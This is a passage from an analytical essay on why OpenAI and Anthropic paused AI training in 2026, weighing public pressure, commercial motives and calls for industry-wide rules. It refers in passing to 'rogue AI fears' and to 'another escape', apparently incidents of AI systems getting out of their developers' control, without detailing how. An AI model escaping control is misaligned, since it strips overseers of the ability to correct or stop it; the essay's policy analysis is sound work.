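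Outside pressure probably played a larger part in the autumn than in August. On September 9, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on the company's public appeal to slow the AI race. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting. Employees had resigned, and former researchers had published warnings that spread widely. These events came too late to cause the August pauses, though OpenAI already had reason to fear for its reputation in August. They may have influenced the September pause, because OpenAI could hardly ignore another escape just after asking for a slower race.

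Commercial motives don't explain much about the pauses. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. Pausing training might have freed some capacity, but the shortage came after Astra's release, so it cannot explain the earlier stoppages. Anthropic may have benefited from announcing its delay soon after its listing. Its shares rose about 7 percent that morning, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, and Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk.

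Both companies wanted rules for their competitors as well. Amodei argued that only a law could make every developer comply, and OpenAI proposed shared standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. Yet both paused without waiting for their rivals to agree. This weakens the claim that competition prevents a leading developer from pausing alone, at least for a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could pause alone for a year or more, as ASL-4 might have required.
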